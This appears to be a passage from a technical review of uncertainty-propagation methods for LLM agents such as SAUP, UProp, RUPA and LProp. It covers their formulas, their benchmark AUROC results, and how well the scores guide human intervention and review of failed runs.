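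These leads don't isolate the benefit of propagation. LProp was trained on 512 to 4,096 questions with known answers for each dataset. SAUP, Tracer and UProp are not methods for revising answers, so the researchers added a final step in which the agent could reconsider its answer after seeing the method's score. Each method's AUROC was also computed on its own final answers, so the methods were not tested on the same set of mistakes.

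A second experiment with Qwen3-8B varied what the first stage passed on. The table gives the number of correct final answers.

| What the second stage received | BoolQ (of 1,000) | StrategyQA (of 480) | MMLU (of 314) | HotpotQA (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Probabilities only, different network | 819 | 334 | 276 | 247 |
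| Text summary of up to 128 tokens | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Full LProp | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Passing on more than probabilities helped on every dataset, but the advantage of hidden states over a short text summary was small. LProp was retrained for this comparison, and its BoolQ result was 840, compared with 831 in the main experiment. On StrategyQA and MMLU, LProp's result changed between the two experiments by more than its lead over the text summary. On HotpotQA, LProp corrected only 21 of 267 wrong answers, partly because it can't choose an answer that the first stage didn't list.

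LProp did save computation. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, it processed 578 tokens per question, compared with 1,633 for SAUP, 4,489 for UProp and 4,733 for AUQ. Averaged over all eight settings, it used 71% fewer tokens than UProp. These counts exclude training.

The researchers built a separate estimator of whether a fixed answer is wrong. It updates a hidden risk state at each step, much like SAUP's hidden Markov model, but learns from whether final answers were correct rather than from hand-labelled steps. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.753 for semantic entropy, which required ten sampled trajectories but no labels.

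### What the methods require

| Method | Access to the model | Data needed beforehand | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Token probabilities | Labelled steps, for the hidden Markov model | A distance model at each step |
| UProp | Token probabilities | None | Repeated runs and several samples per step |
| Tracer | Token probabilities, or text alone if Uₜ is left out | None, but the user must choose its settings | Text embeddings |
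| RUPA | Token probabilities | Trajectories without labels | Text embeddings |
| LProp | Hidden states and answer scores | Questions with known answers | Processing new evidence; sampled candidates for open questions |

Probability theory justifies only a small part of the newer methods. Tracer's assumptions imply its bound but don't determine which signals and weights it should use. There is also no theorem behind giving repetition a strength of 0.95 in RUPA, or behind having a step inherit the average uncertainty of its neighbours. LProp has a better theoretical basis because its training objective combines log loss and the Brier score, which both reward accurate probabilities, but the main results don't include whether its final probabilities were calibrated.

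### Other routes between components and people

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, use "propagation" more broadly, for any transfer in which an uncertainty signal changes its form, its user or its purpose. They divide these transfers into three groups: those within a single request to a model, those between the technical parts of a system, and those from the system to people and institutions. They place SAUP and UProp in the second group, among methods that carry uncertainty along a single path of steps. RUPA and LProp appeared later, but LProp would fit best among methods that convert uncertainty into a new form for another component.

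The same group includes systems that use uncertainty to decide when to send a question to a stronger model or ask the user for clarification. Uncertainty from a run can also be used after it ends, as when developers use it to remove unreliable examples from the next model's training data. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, a company's assistant can't find a policy on purchases for contractors. It warns the employee to ask a human reviewer, and repeated cases become a record for the people who oversee the system.

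Each transfer can change how people or programs interpret the signal. They may treat a verifier's score for one draft as evidence that the whole system is reliable, or use a score meant for ranking as the threshold for an automatic action. Xia and colleagues also point out that richer signals are harder to pass between components. For example, LProp's 64 numbers are specific to one model, so changing the model may require retraining. A written warning is less precise, but any model or person can read it.

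## What the formulas say about reducing risk

An agent that is unsure what a user wants can ask before it commits to anything. An uncertainty score for the trajectory that guides such choices should fall when a question makes failure less likely. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents*, argue that existing scores can't do this reliably because they treat all kinds of action alike. They start from a general formula for a trajectory's uncertainty.

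### Query, action and observation terms

A run begins with the user's request, O₀. At turn i, the agent takes an action Aᵢ and receives an observation Oᵢ. The state Eᵢ holds the conversation so far and the contents of any database the agent is working on. As with UProp's sequence of decisions, the entropy of the whole trajectory is a sum with one term for each event, given what came before it:

H(trajectory) = H(O₀) + Σᵢ [H(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + H(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)].

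This version treats the task specification as fixed. The terms measure how much requests vary, how unsure the agent is about its actions, and how unpredictable the replies from users and tools are. UProp (Duan et al.) leaves out the observation terms.

Leaving terms out gives familiar scores. A single question with a single answer has a total of H(O₀) + H(A₁ | O₀), and most methods for that setting estimate only H(A₁ | O₀). For written reasoning with several steps and no observations, let Hᵢ be the entropy of step i. Then

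Σᵢ Hᵢ ≥ maxᵢ Hᵢ ≥ Σᵢ wᵢHᵢ

for any non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of 1 on the last step gives the last-step score.

Oh and colleagues classify SAUP as a weighted average, but the inequality doesn't cover it, because SAUP's weights don't have to add up to 1, so its score can exceed the largest step uncertainty. A lower bound can also rank trajectories differently from the total. Ten steps at 0.15 have a larger sum than four steps at 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 (1.5 against 1.0) but a smaller maximum (0.15 against 0.6).

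Oh and colleagues require a score to be lower, on average, for trajectories with a higher reward. A score can meet this requirement and still rank failures badly. Suppose three successes all score 0.2, and three failures score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The failures average 0.37, so the score meets the requirement, but its AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### A useful question can raise the total

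Suppose a user asks a booking agent for a flight without giving a date, and is equally likely to want Monday or Tuesday. An agent that always books Monday will get the day wrong half the time. Asking for the date first removes this error, provided the user answers truthfully and the agent books that day.

The total entropy doesn't reflect this improvement. If we count the hidden date as part of the request, the total is 1 bit whether or not the agent asks, because the date contributes 1 bit and the answer and the booking are both predictable given the date. If we count only visible events, the agent that always books Monday has a total of 0 bits, because all its runs look the same. Asking raises the total to 1 bit, because the user's answer varies. The table also includes an agent that chooses the date by coin toss.

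| Agent | Failure probability | Total entropy, hidden date counted | Total entropy, visible events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always books Monday | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin, then books | 0.5 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Asks, then books | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Replacing the coin toss with a fixed choice of Monday lowers both totals by 1 bit but leaves the failure probability at 0.5. The visible total also does not meet Oh and colleagues' requirement. If each run is scored by minus the log of its probability, then across 100 typical runs of the agent that always books Monday and 100 of the agent that asks, the 150 successes average 0.67 bits and the 50 failures average 0.

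Adding an event to a set can't lower the set's entropy, so asking a question can't lower the total. The user's answer does lower the entropy of the preferred date given what the agent has seen, from 1 bit to 0. While that entropy remains at 1 bit, no method of choosing a date can succeed more than half the time.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measure this kind of reduction as the expected information gain from a clarification C:

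gain = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C)],

where x is the request, Y is the model's output and E is the average over possible clarifications. Applied directly to the agent that always books Monday, this formula gives zero, because its output has no entropy before or after the answer. Averaging its outputs over simulated answers would instead give H(Y | x) = 1 bit and a gain of 1 bit. The calculation therefore depends on a good model of what users might say, and an overconfident agent may not provide one. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, also argue that researchers should study uncertainty from incomplete requests, and follow-up questions that reduce it, because the usual split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for interactive agents.

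### A score that can fall

Oh and colleagues propose a "conditional uncertainty reduction process", in which an action lowers the score only if it is both interactive and evidential. Interactive actions ask the user for information or confirmation, or use a tool to read data. Thinking, changing a database and giving the user a final answer are not interactive. Evidential actions are based on the conversation and the rules of the task, so looking up a reservation number that the agent made up would not be evidential.

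The score starts at the uncertainty of the request. Each turn then changes it by

- −I(Oᵢ; O₀ | Eᵢ without O₀), if the action qualifies;
- H(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + H(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ), otherwise.

The mutual information in the first line is the information that the new observation adds about the request, given the rest of the conversation. The paper writes the change as the action's entropy multiplied by a "gate" with the same entropy in its denominator. The entropies cancel, except when the action's entropy is zero and the gate is therefore undefined.

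In the booking example, the rule works if O₀ includes the date the user wants. The score starts at 1 bit, falls to 0 if the agent asks and the user answers, and stays at 1 bit if the agent doesn't ask. But Oh and colleagues define O₀ as the user's initial query. If every user types the same vague sentence, that query has no entropy and no answer can carry information about it, so the score is 0 whether or not the agent asks.

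Learning more about the request doesn't necessarily make success more likely, even if O₀ includes everything the user wants. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat, but the airline doesn't let passengers choose. The score starts at 2 bits. Asking about either the seat or the date lowers it by 1 bit, but only asking about the date changes the chance of failure.

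The division into kinds of action has similar gaps. A calculation that reveals a mistake can't lower the score, because it counts as thinking. An attempt to book a full flight can't either, because it counts as a change to the database, even though the agent learns something useful from the error message.

The theoretical analysis consists of one lemma, which bounds the score from above and below. The upper bound is the ordinary total entropy and applies when no action qualifies. The lower bound applies when every action except the last qualifies. It is the uncertainty of the request, minus what the observations reveal about it, plus the entropy of the final action. Both bounds follow directly from the update rule. The lemma doesn't connect the score to success, so Oh and colleagues have not proved that the process meets their own requirement.

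They describe the implementation as a sketch, and several parts are still open:

- **Classifying actions.** They suggest fixed rules or a second language model, and provide example prompts. The prompt for evidential actions allows the label "uncertain", but the update rule doesn't cover this case.
- **Estimating observation uncertainty.** This requires a model of how users and tools behave. In tests on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent's own model gave very different estimates for the user's messages from those of the model playing the user. A separate model with a prompt to predict the next observation often came closer.
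- **Estimating mutual information.** This is notoriously difficult for text. Oh and colleagues point to neural estimators and to methods that prompt a language model, but say that the prompting methods don't yet have a solid theoretical foundation.

Oh and colleagues' pilot experiments tested averages of existing step scores, not the new rule. The February version of their paper presented the process in its main text, but the revised version, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, moved it to Appendix E. They say early feedback led them to cover a wider range of practical challenges, with measurements, instead of concentrating on one challenge and one solution. They still recommend the process as a possible approach.

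### Entropy, failure risk and intervention advantage

Entropy over actions is a poor guide to the probability of failure. It also rises when an agent has several good options, such as two files it could sensibly open first. The agent that always books Monday has an action entropy of zero but fails half the time. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the sum of the step entropies over a whole trajectory is well defined but doesn't estimate the chance of success.

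The probability of failure, in turn, doesn't determine whether anyone should step in. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, base that decision on the intervention advantage, which is the expected gain from intervening now instead of letting the agent continue. For an intervention i after history h, it is

E[U | do(i), h] − E[U | continue, h],

where U is the value of the outcome minus any costs. The notation do(i) means that we make the intervention happen, as opposed to looking at past runs in which it happened.

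Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person. Suppose one agent has probably edited the wrong file and another has probably emailed the wrong address. Each will fail with probability 0.8 if it continues. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and a human review subtracts 0.2. The reviewer can restore the file but can't unsend the email. The last column shows the email agent one step earlier, when the reviewer can still correct the address.

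| | File edited | Email sent | Email not yet sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability if the agent continues | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Success probability after a review | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Expected value after the cost of the review | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.55 |

A rule based only on failure risk has to treat all three cases alike. If half of an overseer's cases are edited files and half are sent emails, reviewing all of them gains an average of 0.175 per case, while reviewing only the files gains 0.275. Better calibration can't remove this difference, because 0.8 is already the correct probability in both cases.

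Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the only choice is between continuing and intervening, a score is sufficient for the best decision exactly when it determines whether the advantage is positive or negative, ignoring cases where the advantage is zero. They also show that a strictly increasing recalibration, which changes the scores but keeps their order, can't improve the best rule that uses a threshold on the score. Recalibration can still help when the threshold is already fixed, for example at 0.5, because it changes which trajectories cross the threshold.

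An overseer with more than two options needs the expected value of each one, because an option with an advantage over continuing may still not be the best. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0. If the expected value is −0.8 for continuing and −0.5 for handing the task to a stronger model, the handoff has an advantage of 0.3 over continuing, but quitting is better than both.

Asking the user a question is also an intervention. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and each question subtracts 0.05, asking about the date in the booking example has an advantage of 1 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.45. Asking about the seat has an advantage of −0.05, although both answers provide 1 bit of information. Lin and colleagues relate this calculation to the value of information in decision theory, which measures how much an answer improves the expected result of a decision.

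### Claims that need outcomes or experiments

The SAUP and UProp formulas have no term for the task's outcome or the effect of an intervention, so relating their scores to risk requires additional evidence.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This trajectory scores higher than that one | The score |
| Trajectories with higher scores fail more often | Recorded trajectories with known outcomes |
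| A score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of failure | Calibration against known outcomes |
| An answer from the user would narrow down the request | A model of what users want and how they answer |
| Intervening now would improve the outcome | An experiment, or a causal model with defensible assumptions |

UProp's identity does support one causal claim, which is about the agent's later actions. For the agent that opens one of two files at random and then usually edits the file it opened, forcing it to open the first file lowers the entropy of its next step from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. The reduction is the same whether or not the first file contains the bug, so it doesn't show whether forcing the choice makes success more likely.

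Zhang and colleagues point out that recorded trajectories can't settle this by themselves, because each shows only the outcome of the action someone actually took. Suppose agents alone succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and people take over on every hard task but no easy ones, raising the success rate on hard tasks to 50%. The recorded success rate is then 50% with a takeover and 90% without. A simple comparison would suggest that takeovers reduce success by 40 percentage points, when they actually raise it by 30 points on hard tasks.

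Assigning takeovers at random would remove this bias. Zhang and colleagues instead replay an agent to the same point several times and take a different action each time. This method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, such as a simulated household. An explicit model can sometimes replace the experiment. The booking example needs no experiment because we assumed the probability of each date and a truthful answer. Lin and colleagues note that language-model agents usually lack such a model of their environment, whereas classical planning methods generally assume one.

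### A good ranking still shows where to look

A failure score can still help a reviewer find failed runs, which doesn't require a causal model. Suppose 20 of 100 finished runs failed and the reviewer has time to read 10. Ten runs chosen at random would include two failures on average, while the ten with the highest scores might include six.

A failure score can also be enough for some decisions during a run. If stopping always has the same value, the advantage of stopping rises with the risk of failure. For example, if success is worth 1, failure 0 and stopping 0.7, the agent should stop whenever its failure risk exceeds 0.3. Lin and colleagues identify this as a case of Chow's rule, a classical result on when a classifier should decline to answer.

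Other interventions can help some runs and harm others. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

pr − (1 − p)d,

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it spoils. The change is positive when p exceeds d/(r + d). If r and d are the same at every level of risk, the benefit rises with p, and ranking runs by risk also ranks them by the benefit of intervening. But we still need r and d to decide how far down the list to go. With r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, intervening helps once the failure risk exceeds 0.2. With the two values swapped, the threshold is 0.8.

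This defence works better on some tasks than on others. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues found that a controller trained on the results of interventions did only slightly better than a failure score, even when the intervention supplied the correct answer. They suggest that the failure score may already contain much of the information needed for the decision on this task.

Ranking runs by failure risk is misleading when the riskiest runs are also the hardest to rescue. Suppose a run fails with probability p, and an intervention rescues a share r = 1 − p of failures and never spoils a success. The intervention then lowers the failure risk by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9. An overseer who starts with the riskiest runs would spend the most effort on runs that the intervention rarely rescues.

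## Benchmark tests: do propagated scores predict failure better?

To test how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones, researchers run an agent on a benchmark, mark each run as a success or a failure, and calculate the score's AUROC. SAUP, UProp and RUPA all beat simpler scores on average in their developers' tests. Other researchers found modest gains for SAUP and UProp, but scores modelled on SAUP did worse than guessing on customer-service tasks.

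### SAUP on three question sets

Zhao and colleagues tested ReAct agents built on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all released in 2024. The agents answered 2,000 HotpotQA questions that require facts from several pages, 229 true-or-false questions from StrategyQA, and ten multiple-choice questions from each subject in MMLU. They could search Google for MMLU and Wikipedia for the other two. The baselines were single-step measures, which ignore the uncertainty of earlier steps.

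SAUP's largest lead over the best baseline came on StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B, where its AUROC was 0.787 and semantic entropy's was 0.599. Its smallest lead was on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, at 0.778 against 0.772. Semantic entropy was usually the strongest baseline for the Llama models, but the GPT-4o results don't include it.

These comparisons test three changes at once: SAUP uses every step, weights the steps by their distance from the task, and learns the weights with a hidden Markov model. Zhao and colleagues also report versions with only some of these changes, so we can estimate what each one adds. The table averages their results over the three models.

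| Score | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy, last step only | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.607 | 0.626 |
| Root mean square, equal weights | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.645 | 0.668 |
| Weights from position | 0.753 | 0.628 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| Weights from plain distances | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.790 | 0.726 |
| Weights from the hidden Markov model | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.793 | 0.735 |

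Using all the steps accounts for 0.042 of the total gain of 0.109, and the plain distances account for 0.058. The hidden Markov model adds only 0.009, although it is the only part that needs hand-labelled steps. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, it did slightly worse than all three unweighted averages in the paper (0.778 against 0.781 to 0.785).

The AUROC gain over an unweighted root mean square also varies, from about 0.03 on HotpotQA and MMLU to 0.15 on StrategyQA, the smallest of the three sets. If a third of the StrategyQA answers were wrong, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.79 would be about 0.03. The gain from distance weights there is therefore too large to attribute to chance, but the further gain from the hidden Markov model is too small to detect.

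Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAUP helps most on harder questions because longer runs accumulate more uncertainty. But the distances may predict failure by themselves, since an agent whose searches don't match the question may be likely to fail however confident it is. The tables include no score based on distances alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from propagating uncertainty and how much from detecting irrelevant text.

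### UProp against averaged entropy

Duan and colleagues tested UProp on 144 tasks from AgentBench-OS, in which the agent types commands into a Linux system, and on 200 StrategyQA questions. They compared it with seven single-step measures, each averaged over the steps and then over the sampled runs. The baselines used the same samples, so UProp had no advantage in computation. The paper also describes a HotpotQA test with 500 questions, but the AUROC tables don't include it.

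UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.771 across five models on AgentBench-OS, against 0.748 for predictive entropy, the best baseline. On StrategyQA the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. Predictive entropy did better in two of the ten comparisons, with Qwen2.5 72B on AgentBench-OS (0.707 against 0.704) and with GPT-3.5 Turbo on StrategyQA (0.623 against 0.604). When Duan and colleagues combined the steps by root mean square instead, predictive entropy also did better with GPT-4.1 Nano on StrategyQA (0.551 against 0.544).

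Much of UProp's average lead on StrategyQA comes from Gemma 2 27B, with which UProp scored 0.766 and predictive entropy scored 0.669. Without Gemma, the average lead falls from 0.035 to 0.019.

These leads are small for tests of this size. On AgentBench-OS, most models succeeded on about 30% of the tasks, or about 44 successes and 100 failures. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.78 would then be between 0.038 and 0.045 by a common approximation, depending on whether failures or successes count as the positive class. A 95% interval for one model's AUROC would therefore extend about 0.08 in each direction, more than the largest lead over predictive entropy on these tasks, which is 0.054.

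Paired comparisons are more precise than this suggests, because both scores rank the same runs. If an unusual set of tasks lowers one AUROC, it will often lower the other too. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUROCs, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.03. Duan and colleagues report no intervals or paired tests. If the ten comparisons were independent coin tosses, UProp would score higher in at least eight about 5% of the time, but they aren't independent, because the models worked on the same tasks.

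### What UProp's ablation measures

In an ablation on AgentBench-OS, Duan and colleagues removed inherited uncertainty from UProp to measure its contribution, and the AUROC fell by 0.044 to 0.067. They conclude that this part is essential. The table also includes the averaged predictive entropy baseline from their main results.

| Model | Averaged predictive entropy | UProp without the inherited part | Full UProp |
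|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.781 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.782 | 0.747 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.814 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.724 | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.707 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.718 | 0.771 |

For four of the five models, UProp without the inherited part does worse than the plain entropy baseline. The ablation therefore overstates the gain, because it compares full UProp with a weaker score than the one a user would otherwise choose. The inherited part appears to add 0.053 on average, but full UProp beats plain entropy by only 0.023.

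The printed formula doesn't explain this difference. It may arise because UProp keeps only the sampled runs that match the answer, and averaging over fewer runs makes a score noisier. The inherited part alone had an average AUROC of 0.740, also slightly below that of plain entropy.

Duan and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which a system declines to give its most uncertain answers. They measured the accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged across rejection rates. On StrategyQA, UProp averaged 76.4% and predictive entropy 75.1%. Rejecting answers at random would leave accuracy at about the models' average success rate of 73.3%, so plain entropy achieved a little over half of UProp's gain over random rejection. With GPT-4.1 Nano, UProp's 68.5% was slightly below the model's success rate of 69.1%.

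### RUPA's comparison on newer agents

*From Sequence to Structure* tested all these methods on six newer models with downloadable weights, using τ²-bench, GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The test is independent for SAUP and UProp, which the researchers rebuilt from the papers, but not for RUPA, which they developed. The table gives the average AUROC that the paper reports across the three benchmarks.

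| Model | Entropy | SAUP | UProp | Tracer | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.743 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

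Averaged over the six models, SAUP and UProp each beat entropy by about 0.03, while RUPA beat it by 0.07. UProp's gain is similar to the one Duan and colleagues found, but it is less consistent than SAUP's. UProp beat entropy in only 11 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, while SAUP did so in 15.

The choice of model affects AUROC more than the choice of method. RUPA's AUROC ranges from 0.577 with GPT-OSS-120B to 0.861 with Gemma 4 31B, and plain entropy with Gemma 4 31B scores higher than RUPA with any of the other five models.

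RUPA had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations. Its largest loss was with GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where UProp reached 0.716 and RUPA 0.577. With the same model on Terminal-Bench 2, UProp fell to 0.343, so it usually gave successful runs higher scores than failed ones. RUPA's 0.500 was the best result there, although that is no better than guessing.

In RUPA's ablation with MiniMax-M2.7, removing half of the graph's links barely changed the AUROC but lowered the average precision from 0.805 to 0.654. Average precision measures how many real failures are among the highest-scoring runs. This version of RUPA still beat every baseline in the main table on AUROC, but its average precision was well below theirs, which were all at least 0.748. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

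### Customer-service agents

Bouchard and Chauhan ran the broadest outside test, with five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. Three of the task sets were the airline (50 tasks), retail (114) and telecom (114) domains of τ²-bench, and the fourth was 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each model attempted each task once with its most likely outputs and three more times with random sampling. The test measured how well the scores predicted whether the first attempt succeeded.

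Scores based on token probabilities were unreliable. In Bouchard and Chauhan's main table, 91 of the 240 AUROC values for these scores are below 0.5. For 21 of those, the whole 95% interval is below 0.5, so the more confident runs failed more often. The rule for combining steps could determine whether a score did better or worse than chance. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the action probability over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23.

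The score's relationship to failure reversed between domains. For GPT-4o mini, scoring runs by their least confident step gave an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Users could reverse a score that always had an AUROC of 0.23 to get 0.77, but here they would need labelled runs from their own domain to know whether to reverse it.

The SAUP-inspired scores had the same problem. Across the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, the average AUROC was 0.427 with weights from a hidden Markov model and 0.426 with equal weights. The hidden Markov weights did better in 7 of the 15. These scores don't reproduce SAUP itself, but they show that multiplying step uncertainties by distances from the task doesn't automatically produce a useful score.

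The sample sizes limit what we can conclude about any single combination. The typical 95% interval was ±0.10 where a model had at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and ±0.17 in the other eight combinations.

Oh and colleagues also found weak results on τ²-bench when they averaged standard measures over whole runs. With GPT-4.1, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.580 on retail tasks and 0.611 on telecom tasks. With Kimi-K2.5, its AUROC was 0.468 on retail tasks and 0.664 on telecom tasks, but Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of the telecom tasks, so the second value depends on about four failures. The best result in their table was 0.685, for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom tasks.

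### Why the results for τ²-bench differ

In *From Sequence to Structure*, the rebuilt SAUP averaged 0.66 on τ²-bench over six models, while Bouchard and Chauhan's version averaged 0.43 over five other models. Several design differences could contribute to this gap. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the tokens of each action, while SAUP's formula also includes the thought before it. They also measured distances with a different model and rescaled the weights within each run.

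Another possible cause is that the researchers pooled the runs from all domains before calculating the AUROC. For Qwen3.5-27B, *From Sequence to Structure* reports that sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks, but 0.547 on τ²-bench as a whole. If telecom was the only other domain, a plain average of the three could not exceed 0.502, even with a perfect ranking on telecom.

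Pooling runs from different domains can greatly inflate a score's AUROC. Suppose agents succeed on 90% of tasks in one domain and 10% in another, and an uncertainty score is always lower in the easy domain but random within each. Its AUROC within each domain is 0.5. With equal numbers of runs from both, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, because most failures come from the hard domain and most successes from the easy one. The score would not help an overseer who works in only one of the domains predict which runs will fail.

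The separate results for airline and retail tasks, like Bouchard and Chauhan's, show that more confident runs can fail more often. Averaging uncertainty over steps may partly explain this. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, GPT-4o mini averaged 14.0 turns in failed airline runs and 9.7 in successful ones. If the extra turns are mostly confident repetitions, they lower the average uncertainty of the failed runs.

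### Counting turns and comparing runs

Since failed runs tend to be longer, Bouchard and Chauhan also tested the number of turns as a predictor of failure. This count requires no probabilities or extra model calls. The table shows averages for several scores over the same fifteen combinations of model and τ²-bench domain.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Root mean square, equal weights | 0.43 |
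| SAUP-inspired hidden Markov weights | 0.43 |
| Best single rule for token probabilities (last step) | 0.53 |
| Model's own verdict on the finished run | 0.59 |
| Number of turns | 0.66 |
| Agreement with three further runs | 0.68 |

Counting turns predicted failure much better than any fixed rule for token probabilities and almost as well as running the agent three more times. It was no better than guessing for some combinations of model and task, such as MiniMax-M3 on retail tasks (0.51), but reached 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B on telecom tasks.

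The tables for SAUP, UProp and RUPA include no baseline that uses run length alone, so we don't know how much of their success in predicting failure comes from differences in length. This matters most for RUPA, whose step score tends to rise as a run gets longer even if nothing unusual happens. A fair test would compare runs of similar length, or check whether the score still helps predict failure once the number of turns is known. Bouchard and Chauhan compare the two kinds of score side by side but don't combine them.

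Agreement among repeated runs was often the strongest predictor. To measure it, a separate model reads two transcripts and decides whether they reach the same outcome. A version that takes less compute compares only the kinds of action in each run. On airline tasks, one of the agreement scores had the highest AUROC for four of the five models, including 0.868 with Qwen3.5-9B. However, when Bouchard and Chauhan compared the best agreement score with the best self-assessment on the same tasks, only the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was distinguishable from zero.

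Agreement between runs fails as a predictor when an agent keeps making the same mistake, and UProp has the same weakness. In τ²-bench, two successful runs of a task reached equivalent outcomes 95% of the time, compared with 40% for two failed runs and 22% for a successful and a failed run. With GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, where only 11% of first attempts succeeded, agreement had an AUROC of 0.34.

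### Learning from outcomes

SAUP and UProp specify in advance how to combine step uncertainties. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues instead learn the combination from runs with known outcomes. They calculate 48 features from a run's token probabilities. Some features describe how confidence changes between steps or varies within one, some describe the first and last steps, and a few describe the run's structure, such as its number of steps. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success from a weighted sum of the features. A reduced version drops the features that contribute little.

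The table gives results for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and for the much harder sets GPQA and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam). The baselines are average token confidence at the last step or over the whole run, after temperature scaling. ECE is expected calibration error, and lower is better.

| Score | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, GPQA | AUROC, HLE | ECE, SimpleQA | ECE, GPQA | ECE, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
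| Last step | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Whole run | 0.691 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.077 | 0.136 | 0.433 |
| All 48 features | 0.727 | 0.704 | 0.617 | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Reduced version | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

The reduced version ranks runs better than the stronger baseline by 0.054 on SimpleQA and 0.063 on GPQA, but by only 0.016 on HLE. Yet its calibration improves most on HLE, where the error falls from above 0.43 to 0.031. A model fitted to outcomes learns how often the agent succeeds, which can remove most of the calibration error without identifying which runs will fail. Temperature scaling in its usual form can't remove that error on a very hard benchmark, because it can lower a high confidence towards 0.5 but not below it.

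Learned calibration needs labelled runs, though not very many. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression on 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, and its errors were lower and steadier than those of neural networks trained on the same data. They also trained one calibrator on several datasets and applied it to GAIA without retraining, where it had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared.

The baselines don't include SAUP or UProp. Adding SAUP's distances or UProp's inherited uncertainty to the 48 features would test whether propagation improves predictions over using simpler statistics of the same run alone.

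### What a high AUROC leaves open

An AUROC doesn't determine how many alarms will be false, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.77, and the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of successes will flag about 41% of failures. If an agent fails on 70 of 100 tasks, the threshold flags about 28 failures and 3 successes. If an agent fails on only 3 of 100, it flags about 1 failure and 10 successes. Results from AgentBench-OS, where most of the agents failed on about 70% of tasks, are therefore weak evidence about the workload of someone who oversees a more capable agent.

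Errors in the success labels also limit the AUROC a score can reach. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade answers and found that it agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time. If half of all runs fail and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, even a perfect score has an expected AUROC of only 0.95. On a yes-or-no benchmark, an agent that goes wrong can also still guess the correct answer.

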